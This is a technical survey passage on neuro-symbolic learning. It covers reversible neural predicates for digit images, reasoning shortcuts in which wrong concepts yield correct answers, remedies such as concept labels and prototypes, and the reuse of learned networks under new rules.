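Neural theorem provers now also check the output of language models. In *AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026), a language model proposes steps for an agent in a computer game, and a prover tests them against rules the agent has learned during play. For example, after losing health in a fire, the agent learns that harmful things cause damage, and the prover then rejects plans that lead into the flames. With four different language models, the agent completed every quest, 60% of them at the first attempt. Without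 the prover, it completed 22.5% at the first attempt. With the prover but without the ability to learn rules, it completed 8.3% at the first attempt, because the proofs then relied on incomplete information about the game.

Under soft unification, a high score may come from a close match between two different symbols. It therefore does not justify Shahid and Rothe's description of the prover as giving a provable guarantee that a plan is valid under the learned rules. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) objects to differentiable logic for this reason and keeps the language model separate from an exact reasoner, with no training signal between them.

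Other researchers have kept soft matching but dropped backward proofs. *SoftReason* (2026) answers questions about images using a table of soft facts, which it extends step by step. It does not convert the image into definite symbols before reasoning, so the answer can influence how the system learns to interpret images, but a person has fewer definite statements to check. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) points out that a backward prover never assembles all the facts that follow from its rules. It also criticises relying on learned rule vectors, and shows how to construct the vectors directly from written rules, with a theorem about what they can express.

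## Can a neural predicate be built to answer queries in every direction?

A neural theorem prover can answer queries with either argument unknown, but it can only choose among entities already in its knowledge base. Hinnerichs and colleagues designed a neural predicate that can also generate new images. After training on one type of query about handwritten digits, it could answer every type, although a sizeable share of the images it generated were wrong.

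### Encoder, prototypes and decoder

Hinnerichs and colleagues replace the classifier behind `digit(Image, Number)` with three learned parts:

- The encoder is a network that turns an image X into a position z in an internal space. The position is a list of numbers.
- Each digit has a prototype, a typical point in that space with a spread around it. Mathematically, a prototype is a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions.
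- The decoder is a network that turns a position back into an image.

Both networks are functions and run in only one direction. The prototypes make the predicate reversible because a program can use a Gaussian distribution either to calculate how probable a given position is or to draw a new position at random.

The model works only if these assumptions are roughly true:

- There is a fixed list of concepts, and every image shows exactly one of them.
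- The program knows how common each concept is. For digits, it can treat all ten as equally common.
- The images of one concept form a single Gaussian cloud in the internal space.
- The position contains everything about the digit that affects the image, so the decoder does not need to know the digit as well.
- The encoder can estimate the position from the image alone.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Some people write a 7 with a bar through it and others without, so the encoder has to place two different shapes in one cloud. If it separates them instead, the typical point may lie between the two styles, where there are few real images. A designer could give 7 two prototypes, but would have to set that number by hand beforehand.

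### Four queries

The predicate has a procedure for each of the four basic queries, of which an ordinary classifier answers only the first two.

| Query | In English | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| `digit(img3, 3)` | Is this an image of a 3? | Encode the image and compare how well its position fits the prototype for 3 and the other prototypes. |
| `digit(img3, N)` | Which digit does this image show? | Encode the image and compare all ten prototypes. |
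| `digit(X, 3)` | What does an image of a 3 look like? | Draw a position from the prototype for 3 and decode it. |
| `digit(X, N)` | Which images go with which digits? | Choose a digit, draw a position from its prototype and decode it. |

Prolog answers a query with an unknown argument by listing every solution. There are far too many possible images of a 3 to list, so the neural predicate returns a sample, and repeating the query gives a different image.

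For example, suppose the internal space is a plane, every prototype has a spread of 1, and only three digits matter. The encoder places `img3` at the point (0.5, 0). Since the digits are equally common, each one's probability is proportional to exp(−distance² / 2).

| Digit | Typical point | Distance from the image | exp(−distance² / 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.731 |
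| 8 | (2, 0) | 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.269 |
| 4 | (0, 4) | 4.03 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The predicate can now complete the proof of `addition(img3, X, 7)`, which failed with a classifier. The rules first exclude 8 as a reading of `img3`, because no digit added to 8 makes 7. The remaining reading, 3, now has a probability above 0.999, so the missing digit must be a 4. The program then draws a position from the prototype for 4, and the decoder turns it into an image.

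### The joint model and its lower bound

Unlike a classifier, the prototype model describes the joint probability of an image and a digit:

p(X, d) = p(d) × ∫ p(X | z) p(z | d) dz

Read from left to right, the formula describes how an image is generated. Given a digit d, the digit's prototype p(z | d) supplies a position z, and the decoder p(X | z) turns that position into an image. The integral adds up the contributions of all positions.

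Nobody can calculate this integral exactly, because the decoder is a neural network. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the logarithm of p(X, d). The derivation starts by multiplying and dividing by q(z | X), the encoder's estimate of the position, which turns the integral into an average:

log p(X, d) = log p(d) + log E[p(X | z) p(z | d) / q(z | X)]

Here E is the average over positions drawn from q(z | X). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

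log p(X, d) ≥ log p(d) + E[log p(X | z)] − KL(q(z | X) ‖ p(z | d))

The first term on the right measures how common the digit is. The second is high if the decoder can rebuild the image from its encoded position. The third contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the encoder's estimate lies from the digit's prototype. Hinnerichs and colleagues give this term inconsistent signs in their appendix, but the standard form subtracts it. Training rewards the networks for placing an image near the right prototype while keeping enough detail to redraw it.

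The second term does not contain d, so it is the same for all ten digits and cancels when the program compares them. If the encoder's estimate also has a spread of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance. In the example it is 0.125 for the 3 and 1.125 for the 8. The difference is 1, which makes the 3 e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the 8, as in the table.

The second term is still useful for detecting strange inputs such as random static. The encoder might place static near the prototype for 3, but the decoder would then draw something like a 3, which looks nothing like the static. The second term would be very low, so a program could use it to reject the image. But the program has to check this term separately, because the probabilities of the ten digits add up to 1 even for static.

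Training on the bound also encourages the two directions to agree, because the encoder and decoder are trained together on every image. It doesn't guarantee agreement, as the design of an invertible network does.

### Results on handwritten digits

Hinnerichs and colleagues first checked whether the new predicate classifies as well as DeepProbLog.

| Test | Prototype predicate | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
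| single digits | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| sums of two digits | 94.2% | 95.6% |

The loss is small, although it means about a third more errors on sums. Published results for DeepProbLog itself differ by more than that, and reach 98.5% on sums in *SLASH*.

They then queried the predicate for images, which they had never done during training. In the hardest test, they masked four images in four-digit sums, so the predicate had to generate all four.

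| Query | Generated images that were right |
|---|---|
| single digits | 88.1% |
| sums | 81.5% |
| four-digit sums, four images masked | 62.2% |

Errors build up when a query needs several images. If each of four images had an independent 88.1% chance of being right, all four would be right only about 60% of the time. The last reported figure is also imprecise because it comes from 100 queries.

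To score a generated image, Hinnerichs and colleagues gave it the label of the most similar training image. If the query was for a 4 and that label was 4, the image counted as correct. This method takes little compute and needs no second network, but it can miss several faults. Every image has a nearest neighbour, so even a meaningless pattern gets a label and may be counted as correct by chance. A decoder that drew the same 4 every time a 4 was requested would score 100% on those queries, and so would one that copied a training image of a 4. The method can also be too harsh, since a good 4 in an unusual style may be closest to a training image of a 9.

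The first fault is a real concern because Hinnerichs and colleagues found that the generated images show the features that distinguish a digit rather than the whole digit. Such a fragment may count as right because it is closer to a 4 than to anything else, even if a person would not accept it as a 4. A test with human judges would be more convincing.

On the simple queries, the program always chose the correct prototype, so the mistakes arose when it sampled positions and decoded them. The example with three digits shows how overlap between prototypes can cause such mistakes. The typical points for 3 and 8 are 2 apart, and about 16% of positions sampled from the prototype for 3 lie closer to the typical point for 8. At a distance of 4, the share would be about 2%. But such overlap would also cause errors in classifying real images, which was 98.4% accurate. Either the real images occupy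 a smaller region than the prototypes cover, or the decoder turns some positions into poor images. Sampling only positions near the typical point might reduce the errors, but the images would be less varied.

The extra abilities also make each training iteration take twice as long as with DeepProbLog. The tests covered only images of digits, which are small, centred and easy to sort into ten classes. They show that a neural predicate can answer queries in every direction, but give little reason to expect the same accuracy with photographs or x-rays, where images of one concept differ much more.

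### VAEL and DeepSeaProbLog

Other systems had already combined logic with image generation. Hinnerichs and colleagues object that SLASH must be trained on each generative task, but that objection applies only partly to two of the other systems.

*VAEL* (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) joins a ProbLog program to a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained with a lower bound like the one above. The encoder produces two lists of numbers for each image. A small network turns the first list into probabilities for the program's facts, such as which digits the image contains. The second list holds everything else, such as handwriting style. ProbLog then selects a possible world, for example "first digit 3, second digit 4", and the decoder draws an image from this world and the second list.

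Misino and colleagues trained VAEL on images of two digits side by side, labelled with their sum. They then replaced the addition program with one for multiplication, subtraction or powers, and VAEL generated pairs of digits with the requested result without retraining. This works because the decoder receives the digits but not the sum, so changing the operation doesn't affect it. For the new operations, they show only example images and give no accuracy figures.

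They did measure accuracy on the original tasks, comparing VAEL with CCVAE, an autoencoder that ties its internal numbers directly to the label and has no logic program. The second task used pairs of frames from a simple game in which a character moves one step on a grid, and the label was the move.

| Task | Measure | VAEL | CCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| two digits | predicts the right sum | 84.8% | 52.8% |
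| two digits | generated image fits its label | 79.2% | 51.4% |
| game | predicts the right move | 97.7% | 100% |
| game | generated image fits its label | 81.4% | 0% |

CCVAE recognised every move in the game but drew only the background, never the character. Perfect classification therefore does not show that a model can answer the reverse query. VAEL's result on the game was unstable, with a spread of 30 percentage points between trials.

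Misino and colleagues scored the images with a separate classifier, which read the two digits and added them. This test is more demanding than finding the nearest training image because the sum must match, but two errors can cancel out. If VAEL was supposed to draw a 3 and a 4 but drew a 2 and a 5, the image would still count as correct. The 79.2% is not directly comparable with the 81.5% for the prototype predicate because the images and the scoring differ.

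VAEL's decoder is outside the logic program, and each image contains both digits. VAEL therefore has no direct counterpart to a query like `addition(img3, X, 7)`, where one image is given and the other is missing.

De Smet, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains*, removed this limitation by declaring the autoencoder inside the program. Their language, DeepSeaProbLog, extends DeepProbLog to quantities that vary continuously. One of their examples concerns the weather:

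```
temp(Data) ~ normal(temperature_predictor(Data)).
```

The line gives the temperature a bell-curve distribution whose centre and width come from a network. Rules can then contain conditions such as `temp(Data) < 0`. A position in an autoencoder's internal space is also a continuous quantity, so the program can refer to it in the same way.

De Smet and colleagues trained such a program on pairs of digit images labelled with their difference. Asked for two digits with a difference of 5, it worked out the possible pairs and drew them. When they gave it the right-hand image and the difference, it generated the missing left-hand image, although it had not been trained on this query. It could also imitate the handwriting of the given image by reusing the part of the encoded position that represents style. Generating the missing image is the same kind of query as `addition(img3, X, 7)`, but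 they show only a few examples and report no accuracy.

So VAEL and DeepSeaProbLog both answer some queries they were not trained on. Their decoders learn to reproduce images, but so does a decoder trained on the bound above. Hinnerichs and colleagues add a general design for the predicate that covers all four basic queries, and they measure how often the untrained queries succeed.

DeepSeaProbLog is also less exact than DeepProbLog. It uses random samples to estimate probabilities that involve continuous quantities. During training, it replaces a sharp condition such as "below zero" with a gradual transition, which biases the gradients. De Smet and colleagues prove that this bias disappears as the transition becomes infinitely sharp, but acknowledge that the bias is often hard to deal with in practice.

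### SLASH and missing pixels

SLASH, with its probabilistic circuits, takes a different route. Its users mark each argument with a plus if it is given and a minus if it is not. *Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* defines four combinations, shown here for digits:

| Query | Probability requested |
|---|---|
| `digit(+X, -C)` | p(digit given image) |
| `digit(-X, +C)` | p(image given digit) |
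| `digit(+X, +C)` | p(image and digit) |
| `digit(-X, -C)` | p(digit) |

These resemble the four basic queries, but the signs only select which probability to compute, and computing a probability does not produce an image. The 2021 paper left image generation to future work, although it noted that circuits can generate random samples. *Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Skryagin, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) then listed generative learning among the tasks used to test the language. Some SLASH predicates put a neural encoder in front of the circuit. The circuit then models the encoder's features instead of pixels, so turning its samples into images would require a decoder.

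SLASH is more convincing when only part of an image is unknown. In one experiment, its developers removed pixels from the images in the addition task, for both training and testing. DeepProbLog treated the missing pixels as background, while SLASH's circuit summed over all their possible values.

| Pixels removed | DeepProbLog | SLASH with a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 80% | 76.1% | 96.7% |
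| 90% | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| 97% | 32.5% | 82.6% |

DeepProbLog's results varied greatly between runs once 80% or more of the pixels were missing, with spreads of 18 to 29 points. The prototype predicate has no equivalent to this summation because its encoder needs a complete image. It can fill in a wholly unknown image but has no built-in method for a partly known one, so it does not support every practical kind of query.

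The circuit is more flexible but less accurate than an ordinary classifier. With complete images, SLASH predicted 95.3% of sums correctly with a circuit and 98.8% with a classifier. Approximation also reduced the circuit's accuracy sharply. When the developers kept only the ten most probable solutions in sums of four digits, accuracy with the circuit fell from 95.1% to 33.0%, while the classifier stayed at 98.8%. They explain that the circuit learns some wrong digits early on and then reinforces them by repeatedly ranking them as most likely.

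### Looking at a learned 3

Image queries also let a user inspect the predicate. To see what it has learned about the digit 3, the user can decode the typical point of the prototype for 3. Decoding several positions around that point shows how much variation the prototype allows. If all the images had a flat top, the user might suspect that the predicate would misread round-topped 3s, and could then test it on some.

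The fragmentary images may even be helpful, because a picture of the features that separate a 3 from the other digits could show more about how the predicate classifies digits than a perfect 3, which would look like any other 3. But Hinnerichs and colleagues measured whether the images had the right label, not whether people who saw them could predict the predicate's mistakes.

A decoded image may also fail to show how the system classifies, because the decoder draws it while the encoder classifies the images that users supply. A stroke that appears in every decoded 3 may have little effect on where the encoder places a real 3. To check, a user would have to erase the stroke from real images and see whether their positions change. The same test works on any classifier if the user checks its scores instead.

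The label on a prototype needs checking too. When the training labels are sums, only the rules connect the prototype called 3 with actual 3s. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, calculate classifier prototypes from a few labelled examples to make this connection more reliable. A decoder at least lets a user spot gross errors, such as a prototype called 3 that produces 5s.

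A clearly named quantity can also be less accurate than the answers built on it. De Smet and colleagues trained DeepSeaProbLog to read handwritten years anywhere in an image, without telling it where the digits were. The program represents each digit's location as a distribution that a user can plot over the image. It read 93.8% of years correctly, compared with 54.7% for a neural network without the spatial rules. But the average overlap between its predicted locations and the true ones was only 17.7% of the area the two cover together. Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers converted the distributions into boxes. Even so, a user who took the plotted location as the exact area the program had read would often be wrong.

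The prototype predicate gives users more to examine than a classifier's ten probabilities. If it classifies a smudged 7 as a 1, a user can measure how far the image lies from the prototypes for 1 and 7, and decode its position back into an image. But the encoder and decoder are as opaque as any classifier, so the user cannot see why the encoder placed the image there.

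## Do learned concepts mean what their names say?

In the two-digit addition test, the network inside DeepProbLog learned to give each digit its correct name from the addition rule and the correct sums alone. Manhaeve and colleagues also ran three tests in which the network could not learn the correct names from just the rules and the final answers.

### Zeros, coins and cards

In the first of these, each example consisted of three images, the third showing the sum of the other two, such as a 3, a 5 and an 8. The images weren't labeled with their digits, and the only information given was that the addition was correct. The network soon classified every image as a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 is also correct.

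Reading every digit as 0 is the only wrong solution. Let r(d) be the digit that the network reads in images of the digit d. The rule requires r(a) + r(b) = r(a + b), so r(0) = 0 and r(d) = d × r(1) for every other digit. Since r(9) cannot exceed 9, r(1) is either 1, which makes every reading correct, or 0, which makes every reading 0.

Manhaeve and colleagues avoided the zeros by adding a term to the loss that rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often. The network still ended at zero when this term had a weight of 2, sometimes learned the digits at a weight of 4, and always learned them at 8.

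The second test used images of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". Two networks each had to classify one coin as heads or tails. The labels don't determine which network reads which coin or which side is called heads. Both networks can swap the names "heads" and "tails" without changing whether the coins match, but if only one did, matching coins would come out as different. These two independent choices, with two options each, give four solutions that fit the labels equally well, only one of which is intended.

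Manhaeve and colleagues trained the program 100 times in each setting. The labelled examples in the table also included which side of one coin was showing.

| Labelled examples | Intended solution | Equivalent wrong solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without labelled examples, 44 runs found a solution, and 11 of those found the intended one. This is the quarter one would expect if all four solutions were equally likely. Labels for one coin are enough because they fix what one network reads and which of its outputs means heads. The labels "same" and "different" then fix the other network.

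The third test was a simplified poker game with jacks, queens, kings and aces. The program received four cards, two for each player, and learned from the probability that the game would end in a win, a loss or a draw. It also had to learn how often each card was the fifth, hidden card. In six of ten runs, the network classified every card correctly, and the learned frequencies were within half a percentage point of the true ones. The other four runs failed, although a tenth of the training examples identified the hidden card. In some of these runs the network swapped cards, such as queens and aces, and in others it merged them, labeling both queens and kings as "king".

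### Counting reasoning shortcuts

The zeros, the reversed coins and the swapped cards are all reasoning shortcuts, in which wrong concepts lead to correct final answers. Marconato and colleagues define them with two functions. Let g be the true concepts in an input and α(g) the concepts that the network predicts for it. Let β be the rules, which turn concepts into an answer. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if

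β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, and α(g) ≠ g for some possible g.

With reversed coins, for example, g = (heads, tails) becomes α(g) = (tails, heads), and β gives "different" for both.

To count the shortcuts in a task, one goes through every possible α, keeps those that always give the right answer, and subtracts 1 for the correct α. There is a simple formula if the training data contain every combination of concepts and the network can learn any α. If M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can confuse them in M^M ways without a single wrong answer. Multiplying over the answers y gives

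number of shortcuts = (product of M_y^M_y over all answers y) − 1

For the coins, two combinations lead to "same" and two to "different", so there are 2² × 2² − 1 = 15 shortcuts. Three of these are among the four solutions above, which assume that each network reads one coin. In the other twelve, at least one network's output does not simply follow one coin. For instance, the first network could always answer "heads" while the second answers "heads" if the coins match and "tails" if they don't. If the designers cut the image in half and gave each network one coin, the only remaining shortcut would be to reverse both names.

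The self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Three combinations of these two concepts lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ − 1 = 26 shortcuts. If the network also predicts green lights, which the rule does not mention, six combinations lead to "stop" and two to "go", so there are 6⁶ × 2² − 1 = 186,623 shortcuts.

More training data of the same kind would not reduce these numbers, since the formula already assumes that every combination occurs. Switching to another system would not help either. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks handle uncertain concepts differently, but they produce the same conclusions when the concepts are certain, so they share these shortcuts.

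A network can also split its probability among several wrong interpretations of the concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that in systems based on probabilistic logic, every such mixture combines shortcuts already counted. So if the count is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts. The proof assumes that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer.

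### When do the rules settle the meaning?

With some rules, a correct answer requires correct concepts. If A and B are concepts with values 0 or 1, the answer 2A + B is different for each of the four combinations. The answer "A or B" is the same for three of them, so it can be correct even when the concepts are wrong.

Addition has no shortcuts if the same network classifies each image separately and the training data contain pairs of equal digits. Two images of the digit d have the label 2d. The network classifies both as r(d), so to predict the correct sum it must satisfy 2 × r(d) = 2d, which gives r(d) = d. This explains why DeepProbLog's network learned to classify digits from sums. The argument fails for coins because two heads and two tails have the same label.

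The argument also assumes that the network's answers are all correct. For networks that still make mistakes, Marconato and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee. With two images, the bound on concept errors falls only with the square root of the answer errors, so cutting answer errors to a hundredth cuts the bound to a tenth.

Gaps in the training data can bring shortcuts back. If the only sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. The first new sum determines the reading of 5, which determines 4 through 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 through 5 + 3 = 8. The reading of 3 then determines 2 through 3 + 2 = 5.

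In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) turn this kind of argument into a general test. They treat the meaning of each network output as an unknown and have a solver search for every assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules. They show that checking whether two names can be swapped is not enough to rule out other meanings. Their example has three outputs, each of which must be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The readings 0, 1, 2; 1, 2, 0; and 2, 0, 1 all satisfy this rule, but swapping any two names breaks it.

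They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is quick to verify once found, but no known method can always confirm quickly that a task has none. In practice, their solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

| Task | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two outputs share a meaning | Meanings fixed by hand to remove all shortcuts |
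|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (are two binary digits different?) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (four sums of digits from 0 to 4) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (a limited set of sums) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of coloured shapes) | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | about 7, in 80% of attempts |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
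| SDD-OIA (driving) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | no success |

MNIST-Half shows why the second column matters. Its four sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network can get all of them right while reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both readings give two different digits the same value, so requiring a different value for each digit rules them out.

The last column refers to the first column of counts, and a better search might need fewer fixed meanings. In BDD-OIA, though, the successful search had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not reduce the number needed. For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight invented examples instead of the full training data, and they simplified Kandinsky, so the real tasks may have fewer shortcuts. Even so, the arithmetic tasks on which researchers often demonstrate these systems come close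 to determining what their concepts mean, while the driving tasks are far from doing so.

### Satisfying a rule by default

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning the concept the rule was meant to teach. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier trained without labels for the digit 6. Instead, a rule states that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the image itself is a 6. The network should use its knowledge of 9s to learn what a 6 looks like. But a rule of the form "if P then Q" is also true whenever P is false. If the network never classifies a rotated image as a 9, the rule always holds and the network learns nothing about 6s.

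Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. A reasoning shortcut is a different problem, in which the system reaches the right final answers using a wrong concept. With a vacuously true rule, the network may not learn Q. A test on labelled 6s would show this, but the degree to which the rule holds would not, because it is perfect. Logic Tensor Networks are vulnerable to this problem because their usual "implies" acts mainly on the rule's condition, as van Krieken and colleagues found. Takemura and Inoue tie each network output to one specific logical statement, and report that this reduces both problems on variants of the digit tasks.

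### Concepts that carry too much

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't describe. For example, a model that grades x-rays from the concept "bone spur" might output 0.9 for a spur alone but 0.8 for a spur with a narrowed joint. Both values correctly indicate a spur, so the model passes a test of concept accuracy. But if the final stage is itself a trained network, it can learn to assign a worse grade to 0.8 than to 0.9. The grade then depends on the joint, while the explanation mentions only the spur. One way to check for leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and see whether the grades become less accurate.

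Written rules leave less room for this because a person has fixed what they do with each number. Without concept labels, a model that learns its final stage can learn wrong concepts together with wrong rules that compensate for them. Marconato and colleagues call these joint reasoning shortcuts and note that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Concept labels help but do not guarantee that the model learns the right rules.

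### Labels and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts, as with the coins. Andolfi and Giunchiglia do this with very few labels. They classify images by distance from prototypes, as Hinnerichs and colleagues do, but each prototype is the average position of the concept's labelled images. When the rules push an unlabelled image towards another concept, they push harder if that concept's prototype is already near, so the labelled examples continue to influence training.

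The table shows the F1 scores for concepts on MNIST-EvenOdd. A score reaches 100% only if the network finds every instance of every concept without false alarms. The Semantic Loss method penalises a network for the probability it gives to outputs that break the rules.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| redrawing the input from the concepts | 7% | 1% | 5% |
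| rewarding varied concepts | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| labelling every 4 and every 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| all three together | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| pretraining on one labelled image per digit and altered copies | 55% | 42% | 39% |
| prototypes from one labelled image per digit | 96% | 98% | 95% |

Rewarding varied concepts solved DeepProbLog's problem with zeros in the earlier test, where the only wrong solution used a single digit. It fails here because this task has many wrong solutions, and some of them use a variety of digits.

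On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 25% to 94%. Most of this gain came from the labels, since pretraining on the same labelled images and altered copies of them reached 91%. But the score fell to 65% when one concept had no example and to 42% when two had none.

The results on real driving images were much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 concepts in each of 126 images from BDD-OIA, for a total of 2,646 yes-or-no labels. DeepProbLog's score rose from 8% to 16%, with spreads of 13 and 15 points, so the improvement is uncertain. According to their theory, labelling one example per concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence, but only if the images of each concept form a separate cluster. That condition may not hold for street scenes with several overlapping objects.

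Labeling every concept also takes a lot of work. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts to exclude all shortcuts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2,097,152 combinations. Processing each object separately reduces this number, but in a street scene somebody first has to mark where the objects are. Large pretrained models could supply the labels with less human work, though Marconato and colleagues warn that these models sometimes mislabel even basic concepts.

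Another option is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest labelling pairs of digits with both their sum and their product, and say that only the correct reading then fits the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). But a network that swaps 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, gets the same sums and products. A third label for which digit is larger would rule out these swaps. Even specialists can miss such symmetries, which is a good reason to check for them with a solver.

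### Using uncertainty to find doubtful concepts

If designers cannot remove a shortcut, they can at least try to make the system uncertain about the affected concepts. But Marconato and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic predictors tend to be very confident even when their concepts are wrong.

For example, suppose the self-driving car's network is given an image with a pedestrian and no traffic light. The answer "stop" would also be correct for a red light, so a network trained only on such answers should give each concept a probability of 0.5. But most systems treat concepts as independent, so the probability of having to stop would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, although the correct answer is certain. Training can raise this number to 1 by making the network certain of either concept, so it rewards confidence that the answers don't justify.

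A method called BEARS avoids the problem by training several networks and encouraging them to differ in the concepts they predict. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights while another classifies them correctly. Both predict that the car must stop, so the average answer is still "stop" with probability 1, but the pedestrian and red-light concepts each get an average probability of 0.5. The networks agree on green lights, so the average for that concept stays close to 0 or 1. Marconato and colleagues say five to ten networks are enough in practice, but the designers have to train them all.

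A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one model, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later choices can depend on earlier ones. Its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as that of BEARS, and its concept accuracy on unfamiliar data is at least as high.

Users cannot learn from either method what a doubtful concept means. The methods are mainly useful for choosing which concepts people should label first. Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than choosing by an ordinary predictor's uncertainty.

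### A readable rule about the wrong thing

Reasoning shortcuts matter to anyone who reads a system's explanations or reuses its concepts. The shortcuts do not make final answers less accurate on familiar data or make the system break its rules, so someone who wants only correct answers to familiar questions can ignore them.

If a car's neural network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car will stop for a pedestrian, and the explanation it gives will be that it stopped for a red light. The rule about stopping at red lights is correct and easy to read, but the explanation is false. In this respect the user is worse off than with an end-to-end network, which would have given no reason.

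Marconato and colleagues imagine using the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would drive on even when there are pedestrians on the road. All of its rules are sensible, and the engineer who added the new one could not have seen the danger by reading the program. Formal verification can miss the same danger. A proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true does not guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians if the network labels them as something else.

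The best defence of named concepts is that they can at least be tested. DeepProbLog's network classified only 8% of digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, so a test on a single labelled digit would have a 92% chance of exposing the problem. An end-to-end network that predicts sums has no `digit` output to compare with a label. Rare mistakes are harder to detect. If a concept is wrong in 1% of images, a test on 100 images will miss the problem 37% of the time.

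Comparing separately trained networks is also a partial test, and it needs no labels. If the rules and data determine what the concepts mean, networks trained to perfect accuracy must agree on them, so disagreement shows that at least one has learned something else. Agreement is less informative, since two successful runs of the coin test would agree by chance about a quarter of the time, and the networks that read every digit as 0 agreed completely.

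People can sometimes correct a known error by renaming the learned concepts. For example, if a network has swapped queens and aces, exchanging the two names fixes the error. Renaming can't help if the network labels both queens and kings "king", because the network still has to learn to tell them apart.

### Asking for an image of a 3

Querying a predicate backwards could also expose a wrong name. If `digit(X, 3)` generated images of 5s, a person looking at them could catch the swap. This is an inference, not a tested result. Marconato and colleagues discuss redrawing the input only as a way to improve training, where it discourages a network from merging digits but does not prevent it from swapping them.

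Merged concepts should also be visible in the generated images. If a network classifies both 3s and 5s as "3", repeated queries for a 3 should produce images of both digits, or a blend. A query for a 5 should produce something arbitrary, because the network never learned a meaning for that name. Rare confusions would be harder to find, since they might appear in only one of many images.

The test depends on the decoder. In a system such as VAEL, the decoder also receives numbers for handwriting style, and if these also encode which digit it is, the concept may have little effect on the picture. Street scenes are harder. According to Marconato and colleagues, redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, which raw pixels alone do not allow. The test would therefore be hardest to use in the driving tasks, which have the most shortcuts.

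For digits, it is simpler to look at a few stored images that an ordinary classifier identifies as a 3. This reveals swapped and merged digits without a generator, and it tests the network that the system uses to classify. But a person who decides which digits these images show is labelling concepts by hand.

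## How much control do rules, constraints and concept corrections give?

A person can try to change a neuro-symbolic system by rewriting its rules, forbidding certain outputs, or correcting the concepts its network predicts. Each gives control only if the person can foresee the result.

### New rules for an old network

Manhaeve and colleagues tested a rule change on sums of two-digit numbers, such as 38 + 25 = 63, where each digit is a separate image. They took the digit network that DeepProbLog had trained on single-digit sums and put it, without further training, into a program for adding longer numbers.

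| System | Training examples | Correct two-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, reused network | 30,000 single-digit sums | 93.36% ± 1.18 |
| DeepProbLog, trained on the task | 15,000 two-digit sums | 95.16% ± 1.70 |
| convolutional network | 15,000 two-digit sums | 60.85% ± 9.77 |

Both versions of DeepProbLog had trained on 60,000 images of digits, and the difference between them was not significant. A programmer could also have estimated the accuracy on two-digit sums beforehand. The reused network had got 97.2% of single-digit sums right, and each of those requires reading two digits correctly. A two-digit sum requires reading four, so the expected accuracy is about 0.972², or 94.5%. By the same estimate, sums of two ten-digit numbers would be right only about 75% of the time, even though the addition rule is correct.

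The convolutional network for single-digit sums could not be reused like this because it has only 19 outputs, one for each sum from 0 to 18, so it cannot answer 63. Manhaeve and colleagues had to build a new one with 199 outputs. Trained on 1,500 examples, it got 1.34% of the sums right, compared with 87.21% for DeepProbLog.

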